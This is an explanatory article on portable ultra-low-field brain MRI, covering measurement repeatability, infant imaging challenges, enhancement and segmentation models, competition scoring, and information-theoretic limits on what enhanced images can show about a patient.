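Doctors following a patient need to know how much a measurement varies when nothing in the brain has changed. Hsu and colleagues measured this by scanning 20 healthy people twice on the same Swoop.

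If repeated measurements of a volume have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. About 95% of the differences caused by error alone then fall within 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s, and only a larger change is likely to be real. For the hippocampus on combined T2-weighted scans, s was 3.04% of the volume, so the smallest detectable change is about 8.4%. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other structures:

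| Structure | 3 T | Swoop, T2 combined | Swoop, T1 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 0.9% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| Grey matter | 1.1% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Hippocampus | 2.1% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Lateral ventricles | 7.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

The 3-tesla figures come from 45 other people in a public research archive, so the comparison between scanners is approximate. It suggests that the Swoop tracks the ventricles almost as well as a hospital scanner does, but is about four times worse at tracking the hippocampus.

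Newer scanner software may not have changed the repeatability of volume measurements much for small structures. *Reproducibility of volumetric analysis using ultra low field portable magnetic resonance imaging*, a study partly funded by Hyperfine, reports repeat scans of ten people on a more recent software version, using single thick-slice scans. Intraclass correlations were above 0.94 for all large regions, but between 0.79 and 0.95 for the hippocampus and about 0.74 for the pallidum. If hippocampal volume varies between people by about 9%, as in Islam and colleagues' 3-tesla data, the hippocampal correlations correspond to a smallest detectable change of roughly 6–12%.

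If the hippocampus shrinks by 3–5% a year, as in memory-clinic patients, a portable scanner would need between 20 months and almost three years to detect the loss in one patient with reasonable confidence, compared with five to eight months at 3 tesla. Repeating the scans at each visit would divide the wait only by the square root of their number. Detecting a 4% loss would take about five sets of three T2-weighted scans at each visit, or nearly an hour and a half in the scanner. Even these estimates assume that patients lie as still as healthy volunteers and that nobody updates the scanner's software between visits.

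## Portable scans of children's brains

In the adult studies, the portable scans differed from the programs' training data only in how they were acquired. Scans of infants add a change of population to this acquisition shift.

One problem is that the contrast between grey and white matter changes as a baby's brain develops. Myelin is still forming at birth, and white matter without it contains more water, so on a newborn's T2-weighted scan white matter is brighter than grey matter, whereas on an adult's it is darker. White matter darkens as the myelin forms, and for some months in the second half of the first year the two tissues look almost the same, even at 3 tesla. Domain randomisation should handle the reversed contrast, but it can't restore a border between the tissues that is missing from the scan.

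Infants' brains are also small relative to the voxels. A newborn's brain has about a third of the volume of an adult's, so it is about 0.7 times as long in each direction. A 5 mm slice through it is therefore about as coarse as a 7 mm slice through an adult's brain.

Infants also can't follow an instruction to lie still, so researchers usually scan them while they sleep. In *Feasibility and Validity of Ultra‐Low‐Field MRI*, Ringshaw, Bourke and colleagues (2026) checked 535 portable scans of infants in Cape Town and rejected 97 (18%), mostly because of movement. They rejected 7% of the 3-tesla scans. Infants in the rejected portable scans were 7.1 months old on average, and those in the usable ones were 10.4 months old. Older scanner software may explain part of this difference, but the youngest children are still excluded from the data most often.

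Few of these children are in the training data either. Of the 52.9 million children under five with developmental disabilities, 95% live in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Feasibility and Usability of Low-Field Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Pediatric Neuroimaging*. *miniMORPH* (Casella, Leknes and colleagues, 2026) notes that those countries supply less than 3% of the available brain imaging data. The UNITY network (Ultra-low-field Neuroimaging In The Young), funded by the Gates Foundation, is trying to fill this gap. It uses Swoop scanners at research sites in Africa and South Asia to study brain development and how conditions such as malnutrition and anaemia affect it. Outside research, doctors in Malawi also use portable MRI to help treat sick children.

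### Volume and thickness in young people

In *Bridging the gap*, Cooper, Hayes and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 healthy people aged 9 to 26 on a Swoop and a 3-tesla scanner in Boston. Their average age was 20 and most were young adults, so the study tests a mild version of the problem. Each person had six pairs of T1- and T2-weighted portable scans, two pairs in each of three directions, taking 52 minutes in total. FreeSurfer measured the brains, either directly from the portable scans or after SynthSR had converted them.

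The table shows correlations with the 3-tesla measurements, and the average error for a single pair of scans:

| Measure | r, single pair | r, six pairs combined | r, single pair with SynthSR | Error, single pair | Error, with SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial volume | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | −10% | +1% |
| Cortical surface area | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.90 | −46% | 0% |
| Cortical volume | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 | −46% | −19% |
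| Deep grey matter | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.88 | −33% | −11% |
| Whole brain | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.97 | −37% | −9% |
| White matter | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.92 | −34% | +2% |
| Cortical thickness | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.14 | +1% | −13% |

The low correlation for white matter is due to the software as much as the scanner. FreeSurfer's white matter errors on the raw scans had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so it probably failed outright on some of them. SynthSR raised the correlation to 0.92 on the same scans. Some of that improvement may come from brain size, which Cooper and colleagues did not adjust for.

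Combining six pairs of scans helped much less than combining directions had in adults, and it made the surface area measurements worse. Cooper and colleagues used only one simple method to align the scans, and suggest that another might do better. Their study also relied on FreeSurfer to segment raw scans, which the adult studies did not. Running SynthSR on all six pairs was no better than running it on one for most global measures.

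Cortical thickness failed with every method. Its average on the raw scans was almost exactly right, but the differences between people were lost.

Those differences are tiny. The cortex in this group was about 2.7 mm thick. On the raw scans, the limits of agreement for average thickness ran from −0.31 to 0.28 mm, so the gap between paired measurements had a standard deviation of about 0.15 mm. The two sets of measurements were practically uncorrelated, so that figure includes the full spread of each. The standard deviation of people's true average thickness was therefore at most about 0.15 mm, less than a tenth of the width of a Swoop voxel.

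Cortical thickness is the distance between two borders, and a 0.2 mm error in the position of either one changes the measured thickness by 7%, which is more than the typical difference between two people. The same error all around the inside of the skull would change intracranial volume by less than 1%, while people's intracranial volumes differ by roughly 10%. Cortical volume is approximately surface area times thickness, and surface area varies with brain size, so a program can rank people by cortical volume without measuring thickness.

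Even in this group, the error in thickness after SynthSR was larger in younger participants (a correlation of −0.59 with age), and cortical volume showed a similar pattern with every method. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this may be because SynthSR was trained on data from adults, or because the contrast between grey and white matter changes as the brain matures, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

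### The LISA challenge

LISA is an annual competition to analyse portable scans of infants, using images from Cape Town, Uganda and Pakistan. Its organisers note in *Low field pediatric brain magnetic resonance Image Segmentation and quality Assurance (LISA)* that programs built for adults perform poorly on young children's scans, even high-field ones.

In the quality-control task described in *LoFi RADIO* (2026), programs grade each scan from 0 to 2 for seven kinds of artefact. A reliable grader would let staff repeat a bad scan while the child is still asleep. In *Automated quality assessment using appearance-based simulations and hippocampus segmentation* (2024), Sundaresan and Dinsdale trained a network on simulated artefacts and reached a weighted accuracy of 82.3%.

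The other task is segmentation. In the first edition, the best approach Sundaresan and Dinsdale found for the hippocampus was to warp an average atlas to fit each scan, which gave a Dice score of 0.61. This score is a useful baseline because the atlas's only information about the individual child comes from the alignment.

The 2025 edition had 79 training scans and 12 validation scans of healthy infants aged about one to 16 months. On the validation scans, the method in *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (Zalevskyi, Bulut and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.71 for the hippocampus and 0.87 for the basal ganglia (here the caudate and lentiform nuclei). It came first for the hippocampus and third for the basal ganglia, according to the project's code page, the Medical Image Analysis Laboratory's *Segmenting Infant Brains Across Magnetic Fields*.

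The 2026 edition covers 11 structures, including the thalamus, the ventricles and the corpus callosum. *Asymmetric Paired-Annotation Learning for Multi-Structure ULF Pediatric Brain MRI Segmentation* (Pham, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the leading entries have average Dice scores of 0.82 to 0.83 on the validation scans. These averages include large structures such as the ventricles, so they don't show whether segmentation of the hippocampus has improved since 2025.

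### Learning from high-field scans and high-field labels

Zalevskyi and colleagues first trained networks on high-field infant data using domain randomisation, then continued training on LISA's small set of real portable scans. The second stage greatly improved accuracy. For one network, the average Hausdorff distance for the basal ganglia, which is the largest gap between the network's outline and the reference, fell from 6.1 mm to 3.0 mm.

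The choice of high-field data also mattered. Before any training on LISA, average Hausdorff distances for the hippocampus were 10 to 12 mm for networks that learned from infants aged one to nine months and 17 to 20 mm for networks that learned from fetal-age and newborn brains, even though the latter dataset was more than ten times as large. Randomised contrast doesn't make up for brains of the wrong age, because the shapes in the simulated images still come from the training brains. The datasets also differed in how people labelled them, which may explain some of the gap.

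Some of the apparent improvement from training on LISA may come from learning to reproduce errors in its labels. The challenge scores entries against labels taken from each child's high-field scan and shifted by software onto the portable scan. Zalevskyi and colleagues found that these labels were visibly out of place around the right ventricle and caudate in at least 23 of the 79 training cases. A network trained on such labels can learn to misplace those structures too.

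Removing the 23 cases produced outlines that followed the visible anatomy more closely, but it improved the challenge's combined score in only three of the six published comparisons. Misplaced labels could explain this if some of the validation scans also have them, because a network that outlines the anatomy correctly would then lose points.

LISA also includes a second set of labels that people edited to match what is visible on the portable scan. Zalevskyi and colleagues report that networks trained on these labels did better than networks trained on the high-field labels, even when scored against the high-field labels. Pham and colleagues found no such benefit. Their network trained on high-field labels alone scored 0.798, and one that also used the edited labels scored 0.795. But their method never gave the edited labels more than 42% of the weight at any voxel, so they did not compare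 the two sets directly.

The two sets of labels agree with each other at a Dice score of 0.86 in the median training case and 0.66 in the worst. Entries that score 0.82 to 0.83 are therefore close to the point where a higher score might mean a better match to one set of labels but not to the child's brain.

### ULF-Synth: making training pairs from high-field scans

An enhancement model normally needs paired scans for training, and these are scarce for children. Musah, Calcagno and colleagues (2026), in *ULF-Synth*, started with 833 T2-weighted scans of children from 1.5-tesla scanners and made an artificial low-field partner for each. The simulation has five steps:

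1. It dims the image towards the edges, as an uneven receiving coil would, to as little as 30% of full brightness.
2. It adds a random uneven magnetic field and lets the signal fade. Each voxel keeps a fraction e^(−TE/T2\*) of its signal, where TE is the delay before the scanner records and T2\* is a shorter version of T2 that accounts for the uneven field. With a TE of 100 ms and a T2\* of 80 ms, 29% of the signal remains.
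3. It converts the image to k-space and adds random noise.
4. It keeps only the central 45–55% of k-space, which removes fine detail.
5. It discards some of the remaining measurements, as a faster scan would, and converts the rest back into an image.

The second step draws a single T2 value for the whole brain, so it darkens grey and white matter by about the same factor. The simulated scans therefore keep much of the contrast of a 1.5-tesla scan. That would be a serious flaw for T1-weighted images, because T1 changes much more with field strength than T2 does.

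A network then learned to turn the simulated scans back into the originals. Its training penalised errors in brightness and edge sharpness. It also penalised errors in the strength of each spatial frequency, with the most weight on fine detail. The strength of a frequency reflects how much detail an image has but not where it lies, so only the brightness and edge penalties discourage the network from putting a fold in the wrong place.

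For the real test, Musah and colleagues enhanced 79 Swoop scans from LISA and trained a new nnU-Net on the results to outline the hippocampus, caudate and lentiform nucleus on each side. They did the same with the raw scans and with other enhancement models:

| Input to the segmentation network | Dice (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|
| Raw portable scans | 0.711 ± 0.161 |
| LF-SynthSR | 0.651 ± 0.225 |
| LoHiResGAN | 0.740 ± 0.079 |
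| GAMBAS, another enhancement model | 0.751 ± 0.082 |
| Network trained on simulated pairs, brightness penalty only | 0.762 ± 0.081 |
| ULF-Synth | 0.763 ± 0.082 |

The extra penalties made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the simulated pairs. The two models developed on adults, LoHiResGAN and LF-SynthSR, did worse than ULF-Synth, and LF-SynthSR's images were less useful than the raw scans. Islam and colleagues had trained LoHiResGAN on T1-weighted scans of people aged 18 to 81. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because neither model was designed to produce T2-weighted images of children.

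The spread of scores was twice as large for the raw scans as for the ULF-Synth images, which suggests that the segmentation network failed badly on a few raw scans and that enhancement mostly improved those. The network may also have been undertrained, with 250 rounds instead of nnU-Net's usual 1,000. Zalevskyi and colleagues' scores for the same six structures average about 0.82 without enhancement. They tested on different children, but their result suggests that a well-trained segmentation network can use knowledge from high-field scans without an enhanced image in between.

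Better segmentation also doesn't show that the enhanced images are accurate. The new network learned from enhanced images, so it could adapt to any distortion that was consistent from child to child. Three radiologists judged images from five of the children and found every image from the network trained on simulated pairs acceptable for diagnosis. But LISA doesn't release the high-field scans, so the radiologists could have missed a convincing invented detail. Musah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the simulation against real low-field data, and other researchers have measured differences between simulated and real scans. A test on healthy infants also doesn't show how well the enhancement would work for a child with hydrocephalus, whose ventricles can be several times the normal size.

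### Growth curves

UNITY's researchers want to know how fast brains grow and which children fall behind. Ringshaw and colleagues compared portable and 3-tesla volumes in 78 infants from Cape Town, aged about 3 to 18 months. They chose structures that earlier high-field studies had found to be smaller in children whose mothers were anaemic during pregnancy:

| Structure | Correlation | Concordance | Reduction linked to anaemia |
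|---|---|---|---|
| Putamen | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4% |
| Caudate | 0.89 | 0.86 | 5–6% |
| Corpus callosum | 0.87 | 0.79 | 7–8% |

These are high figures, but brains grow so quickly at this stage that a program could rank the group fairly well from age alone.

The program they used, miniMORPH, takes age into account by picking a template brain for the child's age. It aligns the scan to the template and uses the template's tissue map as a starting point for labelling the voxels. If a scan contained little information, the result would lean towards a typical brain for that age. Ringshaw and colleagues also used the same age template for both of a child's scans, which would bring the two measurements closer together.

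For the same reason, the plausible growth curves that Casella and colleagues obtained with miniMORPH, which they developed, aren't strong evidence for the method. Their finding that babies with low birthweight had smaller brain regions is more convincing, because birthweight isn't used to choose the template.

Casella and colleagues found that errors differed between regions and varied most at 3 months. An error that changes with age distorts a growth curve, even if it looks harmless at any one visit. Suppose a structure grows from 4.0 ml at 3 months to 6.0 ml at 12 months, an increase of 50%. If a program measures it 10% too small at both ages, the volumes are 3.6 and 5.4 ml and the increase is still 50%. If the program measures it 10% too small only at 3 months, the increase appears to be 67%. Compared with a growth chart from high-field scans, a normal child would seem to start small and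 then catch up.

Comparisons between two groups on the same scanner are safer, because an error that depends only on age affects both groups equally. But the error may depend on how mature the brain is, since contrast changes with myelin. In the example, the error shrinks by about 1.1 percentage points a month. If anaemia delayed myelination by two months, the affected children's volumes would come out about 2% too low, half the reported difference in the putamen.

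At 12 months, miniMORPH's volumes from portable scans matched those from high-field scans less well in Uganda than in South Africa. Casella and colleagues had built the templates from South African infants, so the templates may fit Ugandan infants less well. The difference could equally come from the high-field reference scans, which were T1-weighted at 1.5 tesla in Uganda and T2-weighted at 3 tesla in South Africa.

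Paired scans at each age and site would let researchers measure and correct these errors. Casella and colleagues had 33 to 45 South African pairs at each age up to 12 months, but only 15 at 18 months and 7 at 24 months. In Uganda, they had pairs only at 12 months, so they could not check whether the error changes as children grow.

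## The 2025 challenge to turn portable scans into high-field images

LoHiResGAN, SynthSR and ULF-Synth each learned from different data, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on the method. In 2025, researchers at Monash University in Melbourne ran the Ultra-Low-Field Enhancement Challenge (ULF-EnC). They gave every team the same paired scans of 50 people, from a Swoop and a 3-tesla Siemens scanner, and allowed no other data. Each pair included T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images, which the organisers had aligned and resampled to 1 mm voxels. The teams' models had to turn portable scans of other people into images resembling those people's 3-tesla scans, which the organisers kept hidden.

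The challenge ended with a meeting in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025. Peiris, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the proceedings, *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Field MRI with Paired High-Field MRI Comparisons for Brain Imaging*, which contain 19 papers.

### A change to the scoring formula

ULF-EnC (2025) announced the results with this formula:

score = 0.7 × SSIM + 0.1 × PSNR/32 + 0.1 × (1 − MAE) + 0.1 × (1 − NMSE).

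MAE is the mean absolute error in brightness. NMSE is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared brightness values in the 3-tesla image.

The formula teams had worked with did not divide PSNR by 32. PSNR is around 30 for a good entry, while none of the other scores can exceed 1, so PSNR made up about four fifths of a typical total. One extra decibel counted as much as raising SSIM by 0.14, compared with 0.0045 once PSNR was divided by 32.

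Several teams objected that they had tuned their models for PSNR. One participant calculated that the original formula would have produced a different winner and moved the seventh-placed team up to third. Islam (2025), one of the organisers and a developer of LoHiResGAN, replied that the intended weights had never changed and that the early leaderboard had shown totals above 3 because of a software bug.

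Neither version of the formula gives extra weight to lesions, and the hidden scans may not have contained many. In *Task details*, a thread on the challenge's forum, the participant trotteligerotter asked whether the test set would include patients. The organisers' replies there did not address the question.

### Many images fit one scan

Khateri, Vasylechko and colleagues (2025), in *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning*, describe the problem that every entry had to solve. In simplified form, it is

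y = A(x) + noise,

where x is the high-field image, y is the portable scan, and A stands for everything that turns one into the other. A blurs the image and merges small voxels into large ones. Between 3 tesla and 64 millitesla, it also changes the contrast.

Enhancement has no unique answer because many high-field images are compatible with the same portable scan. A Swoop FLAIR voxel covers about 11 mm³, so a model that produces 1 mm³ voxels has to estimate about 11 values for each one the scanner measured. Noise makes even more images compatible with the scan.

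Several high-field images can fit the same portable scan, and a network learns to choose among them from training pairs. It enhances each portable scan, a loss function measures how far the result is from the real 3-tesla scan, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The loss function therefore determines what image the network produces when several would fit.

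### A lesion that may or may not be there

Suppose white matter has a brightness of 100 and a lesion has a brightness of 150. If the lesion is 2 mm thick and lies inside a 5 mm slice, the portable scan's voxel would have a brightness of 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120, compared with 100 without the lesion. The noise has a spread of 10, and the scanner records 110.

This reading is equally likely with or without the lesion, so it doesn't help to decide whether the lesion is there. If 30% of similar places in the training scans contained a lesion, the best estimate is a 30% chance that this patient has one, based entirely on other people's scans.

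The model still has to give the possible lesion some brightness in the enhanced image. The average squared errors for different choices are as follows:

| Output | Calculation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no lesion) | 0.3 × 50² | 750 |
| 150 (lesion) | 0.7 × 50² | 1,750 |
| 115 (average) | 0.3 × 35² + 0.7 × 15² | 525 |
| 150 in 30% of attempts, otherwise 100 | 0.42 × 50² | 1,050 |

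A network trained to minimise squared error outputs 115, the average of the two candidates weighted by their probabilities. The result looks like a faint smudge that matches neither candidate. The same averaging blurs the folds of the cortex when the scan does not show exactly where they lie. A network trained to minimise absolute error, such as SynthSR, outputs the median, which is 100, so the lesion disappears.

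Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real 3-tesla images from enhanced ones. It can easily classify a smudge of 115 as fake, because real images contain either healthy tissue or a lesion. The enhancement network therefore has to produce one or the other. If its loss also includes squared error, it will tend to produce the more likely one, which here means leaving the lesion out. If the lesion were 60% likely, the network would tend to draw one at full brightness, even though 40% of such patients don't have it. The discriminator may also detect when enhanced images contain too few lesions overall, which pushes the enhancement network to add some where the scan contains no evidence of them.

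Diffusion models produce images by sampling. During training, the software adds random noise to 3-tesla scans, and a network learns to remove it using the matching portable scan as a guide. To enhance a new portable scan, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by that scan. Different starting noise gives a different image. If the portable scan implies a 30% chance of a lesion and the model has learned the probabilities correctly, about three out of ten images will show one.

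Flow matching also starts from noise. During training, the software mixes a noise image and a real one in varying proportions,

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image,

and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to image, which is the image minus the noise. To enhance a scan, the model follows these directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

A doctor could see from ten samples that the lesion is uncertain, but a single sample would look as definite as a real scan. In this example, a single sample would show a false lesion in 21% of cases and miss a real one in another 21%. Its average squared error is twice that of the blurred average. The same doubling occurs with any model that samples with the correct probabilities, and it lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. A competition scored on PSNR therefore favours blurred averages over samples.

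Zimmermann tried a diffusion model before settling on another method. The diffusion model produced several different high-field images from one portable scan, which made the uncertainty visible, but its scores were not competitive.

An entry from Leiden also gained little from diffusion. Imre, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Bridged Denoising Diffusion in Ultra-Low Field MRI Enhancement Challenge*, used one network, trained on squared error, to convert portable scans and a diffusion model to refine the results. Unprocessed portable scans had an SSIM of 0.569 and a PSNR of 17.5 dB against the 3-tesla scans. The first network alone raised these scores to 0.756 and 22.7 dB, and adding the diffusion model raised them to 0.779 and 22.9 dB.

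### Getting more out of 50 brains

Zimmermann's final entry came fourth of 26 submissions from 18 teams, with a score of 0.779. It was a fairly standard 3D U-Net that took all three portable scans and produced whichever type of high-field image the user requested. The loss combined absolute error, SSIM and an adversarial term.

A network with 90 million weights can easily memorise 50 brains, so most of the work went into varying the training data. The software rotated, shifted and warped the scans. It also randomly changed the contrast of the portable scans in a fifth of the training examples, and added noise and blur in a fifth. The network also trained on two tasks that used only the 3-tesla scans, predicting one type of scan from the other two and restoring scans that the software had degraded.

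Zimmermann removed parts of the method one at a time and measured SSIM on two people whose scans the network had not trained on:

| Version | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 |
| No adversarial loss | 0.80 |
| No extra tasks | 0.79 |
| Only simple rotations, shifts and flips | 0.76 |
| 2D slices instead of 3D volumes | 0.72 |
| No augmentation or extra tasks | 0.68 |

Varying the data mattered most, although two people are too few to draw conclusions from the smaller differences. This makes the network less dependent on the details of the 50 training brains, but none of it adds information about a new patient, so the network still has to rely on what it learned from those brains when a scan is ambiguous.

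Zimmermann also noticed that many of the training pairs were poorly aligned. If the same fold of cortex lies 1 mm to the left in some targets and 1 mm to the right in others, the misalignment creates an artificial two-candidate problem, and the network learns to blur the fold.

### Segmentation as a guide

Grover, Phair and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning*, first trained a network to label tissue on the portable scans. The training labels came from standard software run on the 3-tesla scans and covered six classes: background, fluid, grey matter, white matter, skull and scalp. They then fed the scans and the network's class probabilities into two enhancement networks.

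The first was a CycleGAN, which has one network that turns portable scans into high-field images and another that does the reverse. Training penalises any difference between a scan and the version produced by converting it and then converting it back. Each direction also has its own discriminator, and the researchers added the challenge score to the loss. The second network, T-REX, compresses the scan with convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods. It then passes the result through a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the head, and expands it again. The researchers trained T-REX against a discriminator for about 100 rounds, then without one for about 10 more.

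The final image was a weighted average of the two outputs. The table compares the validation scores with Zimmermann's, excluding the air around the head. The last column shows the result of applying the final formula to each entry's published scores.

| Model | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Original formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.705 | 29.6 | 3.63 | 0.764 |
| T-REX | 0.684 | 29.6 | 3.62 | 0.749 |
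| Average of the two | 0.711 | 30.4 | 3.72 | 0.772 |
| Zimmermann | 0.715 | 30.0 | 3.68 | 0.772 |

Grover and colleagues' combined model leads under the original formula and ties with Zimmermann's under the final one.

Averaging the two networks' outputs raised PSNR by about 0.8 dB. If their errors had been independent and equal in size, an equal average would have halved the squared error, raising PSNR by 3 dB. The smaller gain suggests that their errors correlated at about 0.65. Two networks trained on the same 50 people make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement on a detail is weak evidence that the detail is real.

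The segmentation guide has a similar limitation. It uses the same portable scan as the enhancement networks, so where the scan is ambiguous, it gives them a guess about the tissue. It also has no class for lesions, so it labels each one as normal tissue or background.

### The missing nose

The Swoop's receiving coil is much less sensitive around the nose and mouth than around the brain. The nose was missing from some of the challenge's portable scans, but the enhanced images still showed features there. Grover and colleagues looked for invented detail in this region because the scanner had recorded no signal from it.

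They blame how the challenge measured success. The 3-tesla scans do include the nose, so a model loses points if it leaves that area black. Filling it with a blurry, average nose brings the image closer to the real scan, just as 115 was the best answer for the uncertain lesion. In several cases, models that filled in such areas but produced blurrier images had a higher PSNR than models that produced sharper, more plausible brains.

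An invented nose is unlikely to harm a patient, but the same training also affects what a model does inside the brain. The signal there is weak but not absent, so no black area marks where the model has added detail that the scanner did not measure. Grover and colleagues recommend scoring only the brain and checking whether enhanced images give the right tissue volumes and segmentations.

During the challenge, the organisers introduced a mask that removed only the air around the head and kept the skull. In *Metric Clarification*, Grover asked why masking had improved PSNR but worsened MAE. The organisers replied that the mask removes many small background errors that lower PSNR.

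That can't be the whole explanation. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, a PSNR of 30.4 dB means a root-mean-square error of 0.03. But the combined model had an MAE of 0.067, and the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error. The two scores must have been computed on different brightness scales or over different regions. The challenge's PSNR values are usable for ranking its own entries, but they shouldn't be compared with values from other studies.

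### What a 4 mm lesion does to the score

Even a perfectly calculated score for the brain alone hardly changes when a model erases a 3 mm lesion, as an earlier example showed. The same is true of a 4 mm lesion, which fills about 34 of the brain's roughly 1.2 million 1 mm voxels. At a PSNR of 30 dB, the mean squared error is 0.001, so the squared errors add up to 1,200. Suppose a model erases the lesion and makes each of its voxels 0.3 too dark. This adds 34 × 0.3², or about 3, and PSNR falls by

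10 × log₁₀(1,203/1,200) = 0.011 dB.

In the challenge's final formula, that costs 0.00003 points. Inventing a lesion of the same size and brightness costs exactly as much.

The model could make up the loss by reducing its errors everywhere else by about 0.13%. Grover and colleagues gained 0.8 dB by averaging two networks, enough to offset more than 60 erased lesions.

SSIM is more sensitive, because a lesion affects every window that touches it, but the effect is still small. With windows 11 voxels wide, at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 windows touch the lesion. Even if the score in all of them fell from 0.71 to zero, the average over the brain would drop by only 0.0016. The real drop would be much smaller, since many of these windows contain only an edge of the lesion.

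### SynPoC

Several of the challenge's organisers also developed a diffusion model for portable scans. For *SynPoC*, Islam, Dayarathna and colleagues (2026) collected paired scans from 180 people at five Australian sites, including patients with multiple sclerosis, strokes, bleeding and hydrocephalus. SynPoC takes four large steps instead of the thousands of small ones a conventional diffusion model may need, and uses a discriminator to keep the result of each step realistic.

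The main model was trained on scans of 60 healthy people from one site and 10 patients from another. Its images of 40 healthy people from a third site, which contributed no training data, scored about as well on PSNR and SSIM as its images from the first site. This is good evidence that the model works on scans from another Swoop, at least in healthy people.

Islam and colleagues then measured brain volumes with SynthSeg+. The table shows correlations with the 3-tesla volumes in healthy people:

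| Structure | Raw portable scan | SynPoC |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Caudate | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Thalamus | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cortex | 0.96 | 1.00 |

These figures are surprisingly high. Based on Hsu and colleagues' repeatability data, hippocampal volumes from two 3-tesla scans of the same people would also correlate at about 0.99, so SynPoC would have to measure the hippocampus from a portable scan about as well as a second 3-tesla scan does. If the analysis included the 60 healthy people from the training set, that would help explain the result. The limits of agreement for the hippocampus and amygdala were wider in the patients.

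The results for disease are harder to judge. In a man with hydrocephalus, the lateral ventricles measured 220 ml at 3 tesla, 182 ml on the portable scan and 222 ml on SynPoC's image. In patients with multiple sclerosis, lesion volumes from SynPoC and 3-tesla images correlated at 0.99, but a few large lesions can dominate such a correlation. The examples of stroke and bleeding came from two hospitals. The paper's description of the data lists only five cases from each, and the researchers used those to fine-tune the model, so the patients in the examples may have been among the ones it learned from.

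The researchers tested only one kind of disease that was not in the training data, a single brain tumour, and the results were mixed. They also found that the enhanced images repeatedly showed borders between brain and fluid as too regular, fine texture in the cortex as too sharp, and the edges of lesions as too smooth. The smoothed edges could hide a thin rim or a small neighbouring lesion.

Their most worrying example is a blocked artery. Fast-flowing blood often leaves a dark spot called a flow void on an MRI scan, and a missing flow void can be a sign of a blockage. SynPoC has learned that healthy arteries have flow voids, so it might draw one in the blocked artery and make a stroke patient's scan look normal. Islam and colleagues warn against using SynPoC for clinical decisions without independent validation. They also published videos showing the 3-tesla, portable and enhanced images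 side by side so that readers can look for invented detail.

### Flow matching in multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, a model has to determine many times in a single scan whether a small lesion is present. In *Cross-Field MRI Synthesis using Flow Matching in Multiple Sclerosis Imaging*, Chou, Okar and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching model, SynthXFM, on scans from 102 people and tested it on scans from 20 others.

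SynthXFM had better image scores than Pix2Pix, a widely used adversarial model, and several brain regions in its images overlapped better with the same regions in the 3-tesla scans. Chou and colleagues also report sharper anatomy and much less invented detail.

Like PSNR, regional overlap is a poor measure of how accurately lesions are reproduced, because lesions are so small. A 4 mm lesion has a volume of 0.034 ml, compared with several hundred millilitres for the white matter around it. A more direct test would compare the lesions on the enhanced images one by one with those on the 3-tesla scans, and count the missing and false ones.

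Portable scans also show lesions of this size least reliably. In Thommana and colleagues' study, the labels drawn on portable scans captured only 7% of lesions up to 0.05 ml. A network might detect some that people can't see, but it would have to guess at any that left no trace in the scan. Running SynthXFM several times from different starting noise could reveal some of these guesses, because an uncertain lesion should appear in some images and not in others. A lesion that appears every time could still be wrong, if the model has learned to put one there.

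## How much a portable scan records about the individual patient

When a model produces the same lesion in every sample, the lesion may come from the scan or from the model's training data. To tell which, researchers first need to know how much detail about the patient the scan contains. Khole and colleagues measured this in millimetres in people who had both a 64-millitesla and a 3-tesla scan. They then tested whether the detail in enhanced images belonged to the person scanned.

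### Why processing cannot add information about the patient

Call the patient's anatomy X, the portable scan Y and the enhanced image Z. The model computes Z from Y and has no other contact with the patient, which gives the chain

X → Y → Z.

For any such chain, a basic theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which the scan, Y, reduces uncertainty about the anatomy, X. An output computed from a scan can't carry more information about the patient than the scan does. This is true of every model, however large, including those that add random noise and sample.

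In the earlier example of a 2 mm lesion, a reading of 110 left the chance of a lesion at 30%, the same as before the scan. A reading of 120 would have raised it to 76%. A model given the reading of 120 could draw the lesion at full brightness, but no processing of that reading could justify putting the chance above 76%.

Any further information about a patient has to come from another measurement of that patient, such as a second type of scan or an old hospital scan. Training data provide only general knowledge about brains, which helps in interpreting the portable scan but is the same for every patient.

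The inequality limits how much information about the patient an enhanced image can contain, but the image can still look more like the patient's 3-tesla scan than the raw portable scan does, because the model has removed noise and changed the contrast. It can even contain correct fine detail, if that detail can be inferred from the coarse structure in the scan. The inequality therefore doesn't give a limit in millimetres, and Khole and colleagues had to measure one.

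### Comparing two scans one scale at a time

They used Fourier shell correlation, a method from electron microscopy. A Fourier transform breaks a 3D image down into waves of different spacing and direction. The method groups waves of about the same spacing into a "shell" and calculates how well the two images match within it:

FSC(k) = Re Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²).

F₁ and F₂ are complex numbers that give the strength and position of each wave in the two images, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The sums run over all the waves in the shell at frequency k. The result is 1 if the waves match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Blur alone doesn't lower the result, because the formula divides by the strength of the waves, so a faint wave still matches until noise or distortion swamps it.

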